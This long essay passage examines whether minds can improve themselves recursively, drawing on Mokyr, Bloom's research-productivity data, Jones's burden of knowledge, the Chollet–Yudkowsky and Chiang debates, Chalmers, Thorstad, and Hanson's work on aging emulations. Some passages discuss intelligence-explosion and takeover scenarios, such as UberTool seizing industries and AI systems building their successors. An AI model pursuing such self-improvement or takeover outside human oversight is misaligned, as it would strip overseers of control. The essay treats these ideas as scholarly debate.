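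If Clark and Chalmers are right, people have greatly improved their minds, since a mind with paper can multiply ten-digit numbers. Improving a mind and improving its tools are then largely the same thing. We can still ask how much of the improvement a person could have produced alone. Otto wrote his own notes, but he didn't invent paper or the alphabet. Clark and Chalmers even allow that one person's mind might extend into another person. If we took that idea far enough, "a mind improved itself" could describe the whole history of science.

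### What institutions add

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce a set of logarithm tables too large for a few mathematicians to calculate in a reasonable time, so he divided the work among three groups. A handful of mathematicians chose the formulas, a second small group turned them into instructions, and 60 to 80 others needed only to add and subtract.

This works because the differences between numbers follow a pattern. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7 apart, and each gap is 2 more than the one before. The next gap must be 9, so the next square is 16 + 9 = 25. A person who has never heard of squares can keep extending the list this way. Logarithms don't follow such a simple pattern, but a formula that does can approximate them very closely over short stretches. Most of the people who made the tables therefore needed very little mathematical ability.

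Institutions also preserve work long enough for someone else to correct it. William Shanks spent years calculating pi by hand and published 707 decimal places in 1873. In the 1940s D. F. Ferguson found that Shanks had gone wrong at the 528th. Shanks had been dead for about sixty years, but his digits were in print, so Ferguson could compare them with his own.

People also need a reason to share what they discover, because an inventor might otherwise do better by keeping an invention secret. A patent gives inventors a temporary monopoly if they publish how the invention works, and scientists generally get credit for a discovery only if they publish it first. These rewards can also slow others down. James Watt's steam-engine patent, which Parliament extended to 1800, is a standard example, though historians disagree about how much it delayed better engines.

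The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks arrangements like these explain why progress has kept going since about 1800, when earlier bursts of invention died out. He received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for this work. Mokyr divides useful knowledge into knowledge of how nature works and knowledge of how to do things. People can know how to do something while understanding very little about why it works. Around 1800 Nicolas Appert learned to preserve food by heating it in sealed containers, although nobody knew that microbes spoil food. After Louis Pasteur and others worked out the cause, researchers could calculate how long to heat each kind of food and at what temperature.

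In Derex's wheel experiment, people improved a device without understanding it. Mokyr thinks such improvement eventually runs out, because people who don't know why a method works can't tell which changes are worth trying. He argues that the scientific societies, journals and encyclopedias of the Enlightenment made it easier for craftsmen to find out what scholars knew, and that the craftsmen's instruments helped scholars discover more. Robert Allen, another economic historian, places more emphasis on Britain's high wages and cheap coal, which made labour-saving machines profitable. Many of the early cotton machines needed hardly any science, so Mokyr's account explains why progress continued better than it explains why progress began.

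### Tools that improve toolmaking

In 1962 the American engineer Douglas Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and showed how much it slowed writing. He thought that if every pencil were that clumsy, people would write less and would probably think differently too. Computers might have the opposite effect. He planned for a team to build software for its own work, use it to build better software, and so on.

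*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) discusses why this didn't lead to runaway progress. Robin Hanson, an economist, imagines a company called UberTool whose tools improve one another, and which keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly take over most industries. Hanson considers Engelbart the person who came closest to trying this, though Engelbart never claimed he could take over the world. In 1968 his team showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. The tools don't seem to have made the team extraordinarily productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

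Hanson argues that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Yudkowsky, who replied in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", puts more weight on how quickly a team can use its output in further work.

Suppose programmers spend a fifth of their time typing, editing and looking for documents, and the rest thinking. Software that halves the first part lets them do the same work in 90% of the time. Even software that eliminated the first part would only bring this down to 80%, making them 1.25 times as fast. Further improvements can't take them past that limit unless the software also helps with the thinking.

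Personal computers and the web later improved enormously as millions of people used them, as we would expect from Hanson's explanation. However, Engelbart's team is a single case and it ran out of money, so it can't show what a better-funded team would have achieved. It also doesn't show what would happen if people could improve the part of the work that Engelbart's tools didn't change.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding argues that the latest tools have always helped to build the next ones. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on the chip-maker Intel, whose engineers use faster chips to run better simulations, which help them design even faster chips. Yet Naam observed in 2010 that growth was slowing at Intel, Google and most other large technology companies. Vinding adds that even a company this large contributes only modestly to the world economy and depends on it entirely.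 He expects that if a million times as many people or machines suddenly began working on better software, other bottlenecks, such as hardware production and energy, would soon appear.

A company's growth can slow because it has run out of customers, so Naam's figures are weak evidence about the loop between chips and chip design. The chips themselves kept improving at a steady rate for decades. A better test is how much work each improvement took.

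### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compare the growth of a technology with the research that goes into it:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They calculate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by a researcher's wage, so it includes money spent on equipment. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen to less than an eighteenth of its former level. For the American economy as a whole, they estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

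Critics question whether a constant percentage is the right standard. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre each year, from about 100 to about 150. That was 1.5% annual growth at the beginning and 1% at the end. Bloom and colleagues would count this as a fall in research productivity, but each year's research added as many bushels as before. In the compounding formula, gains of equal size mean that *r* is 1, and the total has no ceiling. Falling research productivity in this sense rules out an explosion on the scale used, but it doesn't mean progress will stop.

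Another objection is that progress comes mainly from new kinds of technology, such as cars instead of faster horses. Bloom and colleagues tried to allow for this with broader measures, such as years of life saved. Medicine has gained antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy, but saving a year of life still takes more and more clinical trials or papers. Clancy finds wide agreement that steady percentage growth needs increasing effort, but much less agreement about why. Later discoveries may be inherently harder, or research institutions may have got worse, perhaps because they reward scientists too much for citations.

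Newer work more directly challenges the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input rose, while the firms' average growth, after allowing for their patents, fell. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) reports that research in American manufacturing became more effective between 1976 and 2018, but that new ideas made rivals' technology obsolete sooner. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* attributes slower growth to markets in which innovative firms have trouble taking customers from others.

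Patents are an awkward measure of ideas because a firm can divide one invention among several patents, or patent smaller advances than it used to. The studies of manufacturing don't depend on patents in this way. It would be too simple to say that researchers have become less inventive, but a society that wants steady percentage growth still seems to need more and more research, whether the difficulty is finding ideas or using them. So far rich countries have managed this largely by paying for more researchers.

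### The growing burden of knowledge

All these researchers have to start from nothing. A library can acquire another library's books in a day, but a newborn child acquires none of its parents' knowledge. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, argues that innovators must therefore learn more as knowledge grows, or else learn a smaller part of it. (The Jones who worked with Bloom is Charles Jones.)

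American patents from 1975 to 1999 show signs of both. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. The age at first invention rose by about 0.66 years per decade, and inventors who worked alone became about 6% less likely each decade to switch fields between patents. The age trend is less certain than the rise in team size, because the public website Jones used had birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and they weren't a random sample. Scientific teams have kept growing, by about 37% between 2010 and 2022 in the sample of papers in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026).

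Great achievements also now come later in life. Jones (2010), in *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?*, reports that the average age at which Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work rose by nearly six years over the twentieth century. About half of the rise occurred because scientists in general were older, and the rest because people achieved less in their twenties and early thirties. Jones (2010), in *Age and Great Invention*, concludes that innovators are productive for a shrinking part of their lives. The world wars provide some evidence that longer training is a cause, because scientists whose education the wars interrupted finished it later and made their great achievements later.

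The number of papers published each year grows by about 5.5%, so it doubles every 13 years. If a scientist reads a fixed number of papers a year, the share they read falls to about an eighth over a forty-year career. This overstates the problem, since many papers are unimportant or irrelevant to a given scientist, and textbooks can summarise a hundred papers in a page.

A simple formula shows why lifespan and learning speed matter so much. Let *L* be the years a person has for learning and research, *T* the years they spend learning, *s* the amount they learn in a year and *D* the amount there is to know in their field. If their contribution is proportional both to the share of the field they know and to the years they have left, it is

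(sT/D) × (L − T).

This is largest when *T* is half of *L*, and it then equals sL²/4D. Someone with 40 years would study for 20 and do research for 20. If the field doubles in size, the most they can contribute is halved. Learning twice as fast would make up for this, and so would having about 57 years instead of 40. Real scientists don't train for 20 years, so breadth probably matters less than the formula assumes. But the best *T* doesn't depend on *D*, which fits Jones's surprising finding that in 31 of 36 fields, from furniture to organic chemistry, first inventions came at an average age of about 29. People in deeper fields specialized more and worked in larger teams.

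A team can do work that no single member knows how to do. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor had the idea for the microprocessor but didn't know how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin, perhaps the only person who knew how. But someone still has to notice that two specialists' knowledge can be combined, and discussion takes time, especially in larger teams. A team of three has three pairs of people who may need to talk, while a team of twelve has 66.

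Adding people to a whole field has a similar drawback. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which researchers must keep catching up with one another's discoveries before they can make their own. The speed of progress then grows only with the square root of their number, so 10,000 researchers advance ten times as fast as 100, and each contributes a tenth as much. Adding people still helps much more than in Henrich's model, where each doubling of the population adds the same small amount.

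Sometimes a discovery reduces how much people must learn before they can contribute to a field. The age at which physicists earned their doctorates and did their greatest work fell between 1900 and 1927, while they were developing quantum mechanics, although it was rising in other sciences. The new theory made some older knowledge less necessary, so a 25-year-old physicist was at less of a disadvantage. The ages began to rise again in the late 1920s, once the theory was established.

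## The argument that only civilisations improve themselves

A young physicist in 1927 could do things that Newton could not, with much the same kind of brain. From cases like this, some writers conclude that civilisations improve themselves and single minds don't. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. The mental capacity that people inherit changed little while knowledge grew most.
2. Knowledge grew because of tools, institutions and what people learned from one another.
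3. Nobody has raised their own capacity in a way that made the next increase easier.
4. So human self-improvement is collective.
5. So a single mind can't improve itself recursively.

If the first three claims are true, it is fair to conclude that human self-improvement has been collective. But the argument's last line is about what any mind could do, and the evidence covers only what people have done. The argument must also assume that the obstacle lies in minds in general rather than in people's lack of access to the workings of their own brains. If lack of access is the obstacle, a mind that could inspect and alter itself might improve itself further than any person has.

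### Chiang's ladder of IQs

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that civilisations, not individual minds, improve themselves in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", an essay for The New Yorker in March 2021. He was answering the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still.

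Chiang describes how self-improvement would work in people. Someone with an IQ of 300 would find out how to raise a person's IQ from 300 to 350, someone with an IQ of 350 would find out how to raise it to 400, and so on. He sees no reason to think that intelligence works like this. Plenty of people have IQs of 130 and a few have 160, but he points out that none of them has made an animal more intelligent or raised anyone's IQ from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier than going from 300 to 350.

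In his view, the stock of cognitive tools grows instead. The passage quoted in Brain Networks Laboratory's *Why AI cannot make themselves smarter?* (2021) gives double-entry bookkeeping and Cartesian coordinates as examples. Simple tools help people invent complex ones, so improvement leads to more improvement "at the level of human civilization as a whole". A critic of the essay mostly agrees with this part in *Until Its Time Comes*.

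The ladder is a good picture of what recursive improvement would require, but Chiang's examples of failure are less clear than they seem. Children with phenylketonuria can't break down a common component of protein, and without treatment most develop severe intellectual disability. Hospitals have tested newborns for the condition since the 1960s, and children who start a special diet within weeks of birth usually have IQs in the normal range. The diet only prevents damage, so it does nothing for a healthy person. But it shows that doctors had lacked knowledge of a particular mechanism, and a high IQ doesn't supply that knowledge.

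Researchers have also made more capable animals. In 1999 the neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues altered mice so their brains made more of one part of a receptor involved in memory. The mice learned faster or remembered longer than ordinary mice on several tasks, which looks more like a gain in capacity than in skill. A later study found they were more sensitive to lasting pain, so the change may have had a drawback.

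Chiang's other reason for doubt is that brains are extremely hard to understand. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped the connections between them but still can't fully explain how the worm behaves. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. This is a good reason to expect slow progress even for someone with complete access to their own brain. However, Tsien's team improved the mice without understanding the whole mouse brain, much as people improved Derex's wheel without understanding the physics.

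### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the neural network tool Keras, argues in "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017) that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture as well as a brain. He concludes that improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up only the conveyor belt doesn't raise a factory's output.

Yudkowsky disagrees with this conclusion but shares many of the premises. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he wrote that humans do not recursively improve themselves in a strong sense. People practise, and their discoveries help them make further discoveries, but they haven't rewritten their own brains. He took this as a reason to expect much faster progress from a mind that could rewrite itself. He answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*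 (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.

Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He says an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

Yudkowsky replies that nobody faces all possible problems, and he uses coin flips to explain. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, a thousand heads in a row are no guide to the next flip, so no method of prediction can help. But suppose the coin has a fixed bias, and any bias is as likely as any other. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the chance that the next flip is heads is then

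(M + 1)/(M + N + 2),

a formula known as Laplace's rule. After 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule adapts to a coin with any bias, so it is more general than always giving heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for only one kind of coin. A person is more general still. If the sequence goes heads, tails, tails over and over, a person will soon predict every flip, while Laplace's rule will settle on one-third for heads and stay there.

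The real world contains many such patterns, so some minds can be more general than others in practice. Yudkowsky's example is that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't. His answer addresses the theorem, but not how much generality a better brain would add.

Chollet next points out that children who grow up in the wild don't develop normal human abilities and can't acquire them later. Yudkowsky compares this with sight. The visual cortex needs light during childhood to develop properly, but that doesn't mean the ability to see is stored in the surroundings. Children have always grown up among other people, so there was no evolutionary pressure for them to be able to manage without them.

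He also points to the board game Go. Human champions learn from masters and records of old games, but the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. This shows that one system can overtake a long human tradition without learning from it. Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because the rules are fixed and a computer can simulate millions of games, whereas a nutrition researcher may have to wait years to see how a diet affects people.

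#### Geniuses and chimpanzees

Chollet argues that if brains determined what people could do, those with exceptionally high IQs would solve the great outstanding problems and take over the world. Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's response: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" Yudkowsky himself replies that human brains are too alike for the comparison to reveal much. If a new mental mechanism needed ten genes, each present in half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, so natural selection would have little chance to favour the combination. He concludes that complex mechanisms must be nearly universal in a species, and that a genius has a slightly better version of the ordinary human brain.

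Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but it would be a mistake to infer that no human can reach the Moon. He uses this comparison against several of Chollet's other points, including that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them, and that any mind is only one piece of a larger system. Both could have been said of chimpanzees, and neither prevented humans from becoming much more capable.

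#### Whether progress is linear

Chollet thinks civilisation has long been improving itself recursively, through books, computers and science, and has made only linear progress. Yudkowsky answers that the world economy has grown exponentially. He broadly accepts that recent science looks linear, but blames bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to hold back a single mind.

World output isn't very good evidence for either side, because the number of people and researchers has grown too, and a society can grow exponentially by employing more minds without any of them improving. Yudkowsky's more relevant example is a group of artificial intelligence researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster than normal, but whose computers run at the usual speed. He guesses that they might progress only 50 times as fast, because they would often have to wait for the computers. The figure of 50 is invented,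 but if brains were not a bottleneck, the speed-up should make no difference at all, which is hard to believe.

### How much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees is due to the brain

The chimpanzee comparison has a weakness, which Yudkowsky discussed in 2013. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and can tell each other what they know. In the experiment by Herrmann and her colleagues, small children did as well as chimpanzees on physical problems and were ahead mainly in learning from others. If most of the gap between the species comes from shared knowledge, a better brain might not bring another leap as large, because a species can acquire language only once.

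It is hard to separate the contributions of individual ability and shared knowledge. Chimpanzees who could pass their skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra, so accumulating knowledge takes capable individuals as well as communication. Yudkowsky also suspects that humans have only begun to benefit from sharing what they know, because speech is slow and nobody can copy a complete skill into another person's head. But he considers the opposite possibility, that the first small amount of sharing brings most of the benefit. A thousand people who share a little might then outdo a hundred million who share nothing, while perfect sharing would add comparatively little. However, the printing press seems to have brought enormous gains long after speech and writing existed, which is hard to explain if most of the benefit had already come.

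Yudkowsky's example of an immortal person with endless paper helps distinguish what a brain can do from what its tools add. By following rules, this person could simulate the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann by hand, and would eventually write down correct answers about linear algebra. But if they couldn't understand linear algebra before the simulation, they still wouldn't understand it afterwards. Tools can extend what someone produces almost without limit without improving their understanding of the subject.

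Adding more people has limits as well. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people. Four young chess stars suggested moves, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. One mind can sometimes beat thousands that communicate slowly. Kasparov had studied other people's games all his life, though, and didn't have to persuade a majority, so the result is better evidence against voting than against shared knowledge.

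### How well the premises hold up

The argument is probably right that inherited capacity changed little over the last few centuries, when knowledge grew most. At its average pace over ten thousand years, the genetic measure in the ancient DNA study would have risen by only about 0.02 standard deviations since Newton's time. The economic historian Gregory Clark has suggested that successful merchants and shopkeepers in Britain had more children, which could have spread traits such as conscientiousness before the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky treats this as a small qualification, and there were few generations in which a large genetic change could have happened.

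Tools, institutions and shared knowledge did produce the growth, but they don't explain why scientists with similar access to them differ greatly in what they achieve. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors with *n* scientific papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there would be about 25 with two and one with ten.

Small differences in ability could produce large ones in output. The physicist William Shockley suggested in 1957 that a scientist has to do several things well to publish a paper, such as choosing a problem, recognising a result and writing it up. If there are eight of these and one scientist is 50% better than another at each, their output will be about 26 times as high (1.5⁸). This fits Yudkowsky's remark that von Neumann achieved far more than twice as much as an average person, though his brain was nowhere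 near twice the size.

Output is an imperfect measure of ability, because early success also brings money, assistants and attention. Losing a productive scientist may also matter less than the figures suggest. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus. Individuals seem to affect how soon a discovery comes, while shared knowledge largely determines which discoveries can be made. These records give no evidence that the most productive scientists had increased their own ability.

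#### Nobody has been able to edit a brain

People have tried to raise their mental capacity mostly by practice, but training studies have found little improvement on tasks unlike the ones practised. Practice changes the connections between neurons without letting the person choose which ones. A human brain has roughly a hundred trillion of these connections, and a person can't see them, copy them or undo a bad change. Doctors can stimulate a brain to reduce tremor, and implants let some paralysed people move a cursor by thinking. These treatments replace lost abilities, and no one has given a healthy adult a larger working memory.

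So nobody has raised their own capacity in a compounding way, but this is weak evidence about what a mind could do with access. Suppose we think it equally likely that such a mind would improve itself or get stuck. Either way, we would expect people without access to fail, so their failure should leave the odds at one to one. For the same reason, their failure doesn't support the belief that access would be enough.

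Better evidence would come from minds that someone can alter. Tsien's mice provide a little, and they suggest that evolution had not made every possible improvement. But researchers designed the change, and it did not make the mice better at making such changes themselves.

### The proportionality thesis

Even a mind with full access would improve recursively only if each gain helped enough with the next. Chalmers states this condition for a series of systems, each of which designs the next. If a system is more intelligent than its designer by some amount δ, it must be able to design another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ. His proportionality thesis, that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence, implies that every system in the series can do this.

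Chalmers can restrict the thesis to one kind of system and a limited number of steps. If each step raises intelligence by 10%, 49 steps are enough to multiply it by more than 100. This assumes we can measure intelligence on a scale where a hundredfold increase is meaningful.

He describes three ways the thesis might fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, each gain may lead to a smaller one, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Chiang's ladder is an example of the third, since people with an IQ of 160 are apparently no better than anyone else at producing people with an IQ of 170.

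Chalmers's idea of an extendible method suggests why. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Programming is usually extendible, because programmers can keep revising their code. Biological reproduction is not, at least without genetic engineering, because parents can't make their children more intelligent by getting better at reproducing. Brilliant people have had no extendible method to apply their intelligence to, so the human record is a poor test of the proportionality thesis. Copying a brain into a computer is not extendible by itself either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Someone would still have to find changes that make the copy more intelligent.

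### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad says he thinks the growth that defenders of an intelligence explosion predict is implausible. He first argues that the defenders bear the burden of proof. If intelligence grew 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take about 20 years. Some defenders expect even faster growth, so Thorstad thinks they need very strong evidence, and that showing such growth is physically possible isn't enough.

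Thorstad warns against extending a curve just because it has been rising quickly. A famous model from 1960 closely fitted the growth of world population and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. Demographers he cites now expect it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers find the easier ones first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Stricter safety rules may explain part of the fall, but research productivity has also fallen in other fields. He accepts that machines could cope better than people with having to learn what is already known. They would still have to look for the harder ideas, because the problems themselves are difficult whoever works on them.

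Even mild diminishing returns greatly reduce total improvement over many rounds. Suppose the first improvement raises capacity by 10%, and each later percentage gain is 0.95 times the one before. Capacity then levels off at about seven times its original level, whereas constant gains of 10% would multiply it more than a hundredfold in 49 rounds. A sevenfold limit would rule out the explosion that Thorstad criticises, but a mind could still improve itself a great deal. He says that diminishing research productivity may not severely threaten advances a short way beyond current knowledge.

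Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. A better memory might not help a person much with finding the next improvement if their judgement stayed the same, just as better editing software can't speed up a programmer's thinking.

Evolution provides some evidence against rapidly diminishing returns. Yudkowsky observes that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is also about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. Our ancestors' brains grew, but if extra thinking had become almost useless, each improvement in efficiency should have shrunk them, since a smaller brain could have done the same work with less energy.

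Human brain size stopped increasing long ago, however, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today. Perhaps more thinking no longer helped people have more surviving children, or perhaps larger heads made birth too dangerous. Either way, evolution selects for reproduction rather than discovery, so we can't infer from it how quickly a mind trying to improve itself would run out of useful changes.

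Thorstad's evidence has a similar limitation. Drug researchers in 2005 found fewer drugs per dollar than those in 1955, with roughly the same mental capacity. This shows how a problem gets harder for minds that stay the same, but not whether an improving mind could keep up.

### Societies inside a mind

Chiang and Chollet used the human case to predict what machines would do, and AI developers now report a limited version of the self-improvement loop that the two writers doubted. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it adopted in May. In September it said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make that rating. OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), though people still set the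 priorities. These are the companies' own figures, and the share of work that a program does doesn't measure how much faster the work goes.

Some researchers think such systems will also be collective. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units rather than upgrades to individual brains. Their examples are primate groups, human language, and then writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand the accounts' role in the whole economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was.

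Their primate example doesn't support this very well. The usual evidence is that species living in larger groups have relatively larger brains, or a larger outer layer of the brain, which would mean social life favoured better individual brains. Even that is disputed, since a 2017 study found that diet predicted primate brain size better than group size did. The scribe is a better example, because writing let ordinary people run something that none of them fully understood.

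Evans and colleagues also report that some AI models do better on hard problems by producing a kind of internal debate, in which different points of view question and correct one another. Rewarding a model only for correct answers made this behaviour more common, and encouraging the debate made the answers more accurate. If reasoning works best as a conversation, as they suggest, a single system may be able to supply both sides. This weakens the inference from "intelligence is social" to "a single mind can't improve itself", although an internal debate can't provide facts the model hasn't learned.

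Almost twenty years earlier, the engineer J. Storrs Hall reached a related conclusion in *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007). He agrees that humans show no runaway self-improvement, but sees no upper bound on what the scientific community can learn. Individuals fall short, in his view, because they are slow to store what they learn, probably have limited room for it, and grow old and die. He argues that anyone who could build a machine with one person's abilities could also build one that imitates the whole community. Whether that machine would be one mind or many is partly a matter of definition.

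## Whether a mind would decline over centuries of experience

Hall thought that individuals fall behind a scientific community partly because they grow old and die. An emulation needn't die at 80, and at 1,000 times normal speed it could live through centuries within a single calendar year. But the extra time would do little for self-improvement if the emulation's mind became rigid, confused or tired of living.

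Nobody has direct evidence about whether a mind would decline over centuries. The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, died in 1997 at the age of 122, so every claim about a mind 300 or 1,000 years old is extrapolated from other evidence.

A mind might decline because its body ages. Neurons lose connections, blood vessels stiffen and diseases such as Alzheimer's destroy tissue, but an emulation doesn't have to copy any of this. Learning itself might also cause decline, if old knowledge and habits interfered with new ones. An emulation would have that problem too, since it would learn as the brain does. Finally, the conditions of a very long life, such as isolation or boredom, might harm a mind even if its hardware and memory worked perfectly.

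These causes are hard to separate in people, because everyone's body ages while they learn. Laboratory mice spend their lives in small cages with hardly anything to learn, yet they learn mazes more slowly in old age, so bodily ageing must cause some of the decline.

Normal development also makes brains less flexible. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and his colleagues used an enzyme to dissolve the mesh of molecules around neurons in the visual cortex of adult rats. The cortex could then reorganise when one eye was closed, as it normally does only in young animals. An accurate emulation of an adult brain would include this mesh and any damage present when the brain was scanned.

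### Hanson's comparison with old software

Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote about UberTool, thinks that learning would eventually make a mind useless for work. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy run by brain emulations, or "ems". He argues that brains become inflexible as they adapt to particular circumstances, so old ems can't compete with younger ones and have to retire. The book's summary gives a few subjective centuries for this, but in an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, Hanson suggested a useful career of perhaps one century. He said on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that a typical em would live through that century in about a month.

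Hanson expects most ems to be most productive at 50 or older, so he thinks any harm from experience comes later. Competition also matters in his account, because an em that can still do everything it could do at 50 will lose its job if a younger one learns the new version of the job faster. It could then run very slowly, which costs little, though Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, notes that an em without savings might be erased.

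Hanson's argument relies on several analogies. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he points out that an owner can keep a car going indefinitely by replacing its parts. But the parts of a firm, a legal system or a large program have adjusted to one another, so it is hard to replace one without disturbing the rest. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, he separates a system's content, which people can change without affecting much else, from its architecture, which they can't. As content accumulates, the architecture gets harder to change. A touch typist, for example, can learn to type a new word in seconds, but switching to a different keyboard layout takes weeks because every word the typist knows depends on the old layout.

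The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagrees in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015). He points to Linux, which Linus Torvalds wrote for one type of personal computer and which now runs much of the internet. Over 14,000 programmers had contributed more than 20 million lines of code, and Lemire thinks their revisions made it far more flexible. They could revise it so much because Linux consists of modules. If the sound stops working, the fault is probably in the few thousand lines that control the sound. Lemire thinks brains are modular too, since a stroke can destroy someone's ability to read without affecting much else. As an example of replacing a module in his own mind, he describes teaching himself a way to test whether a number is divisible by 7. He later learned a better one while teaching his son, and now he can barely remember the first.

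Hanson replies that systems like Linux last because their core architecture happens to suit a stable problem, and that people usually start again when they need a very different one. This is plausible, but it makes his hypothesis hard to test, because he can say of any old system that does well that its architecture suited the problem. Lemire proposes measuring whether heavily revised software ages faster than software left alone, and he expects it to age more slowly. His test has a problem too, because programmers put the most work into programs that were good to begin with.

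Linux may also be a poor model for a mind, because people can't undo a bad change in their brains as programmers can in code. In another post from the same year, Lemire (2015) himself describes rigidity as a general process. A machine trained for years on one task may be so well adjusted that any small change makes it worse, so it stops improving, even though a very different design would do better. He adds that a new program that starts from different assumptions can overtake it.

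Hanson mentions an exception, which is that species that can live in many environments seem to remain adaptable for millions of years. But a species constantly replaces its members, and each newborn starts without its parents' habits. Civilisations renew themselves in the same way, which may be one reason they can keep improving. If Hanson is right, a single mind would lack this advantage, and he expects the em economy to get it by scanning young people. His *How Culturally Plastic?* discusses a critic's doubts about his prediction that the em economy would scan at least dozens of children.

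### What happens to ability in old age

Hanson's main evidence about people is that they rely less on fluid intelligence and more on crystallized intelligence as they age. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* summarises earlier research comparing people of different ages. Fluid ability and mental speed peak in the twenties and then decline, while crystallized ability grows until the fifties or sixties and holds up until about 75. Even in their seventies and eighties, people tend to know more words than young adults. But they are worse at working out an unfamiliar word's meaning from context, according to *Older adults' recognition of medical terminology in hospital noise*.

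Comparing older and younger people at the same time can exaggerate the decline because of the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores across generations. When scores were rising by three points a decade, a 65-year-old who had lost nothing since the age of 25 would still have scored about 12 points below current 25-year-olds.

Retesting the same people avoids this problem. *Age and cognitive decline in the UK Biobank*, a study of people who were 38 to 73 when it began, found that individuals' visual memory and speed declined much less than the differences between age groups suggested. It concluded that decline before 65 is small. But retesting can hide decline, since people get better at a test they have taken before and low scorers tend to drop out. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* mentions an American study that gave some people the same test as many as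 11 times. In the Seattle Longitudinal Study, 2,777 of 4,850 people came back after seven years, according to *Cognition in Healthy Aging*.

The psychologist Timothy Salthouse has tried to avoid both problems with what *A Subtype Perspective on Cognitive Trajectories in Healthy Aging* calls quasi-longitudinal data. He compares people born at the same time but tested at different ages. Each person takes the test only once, so nobody has had practice or a chance to drop out. The declines he finds are close to the differences between age groups. *Longitudinal Changes in Auditory and Cognitive Function in Middle-Aged and Older Adults* reports a similar result from retesting 98 people after a gap long enough for the effect of practice to disappear. The decline in reasoning and speed is therefore probably real, though researchers still disagree about when it begins. It also involves more than one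 quantity, since *Different measures of working memory decline at different rates across adult ageing* reports that even scores on different tests of working memory fall at different rates.

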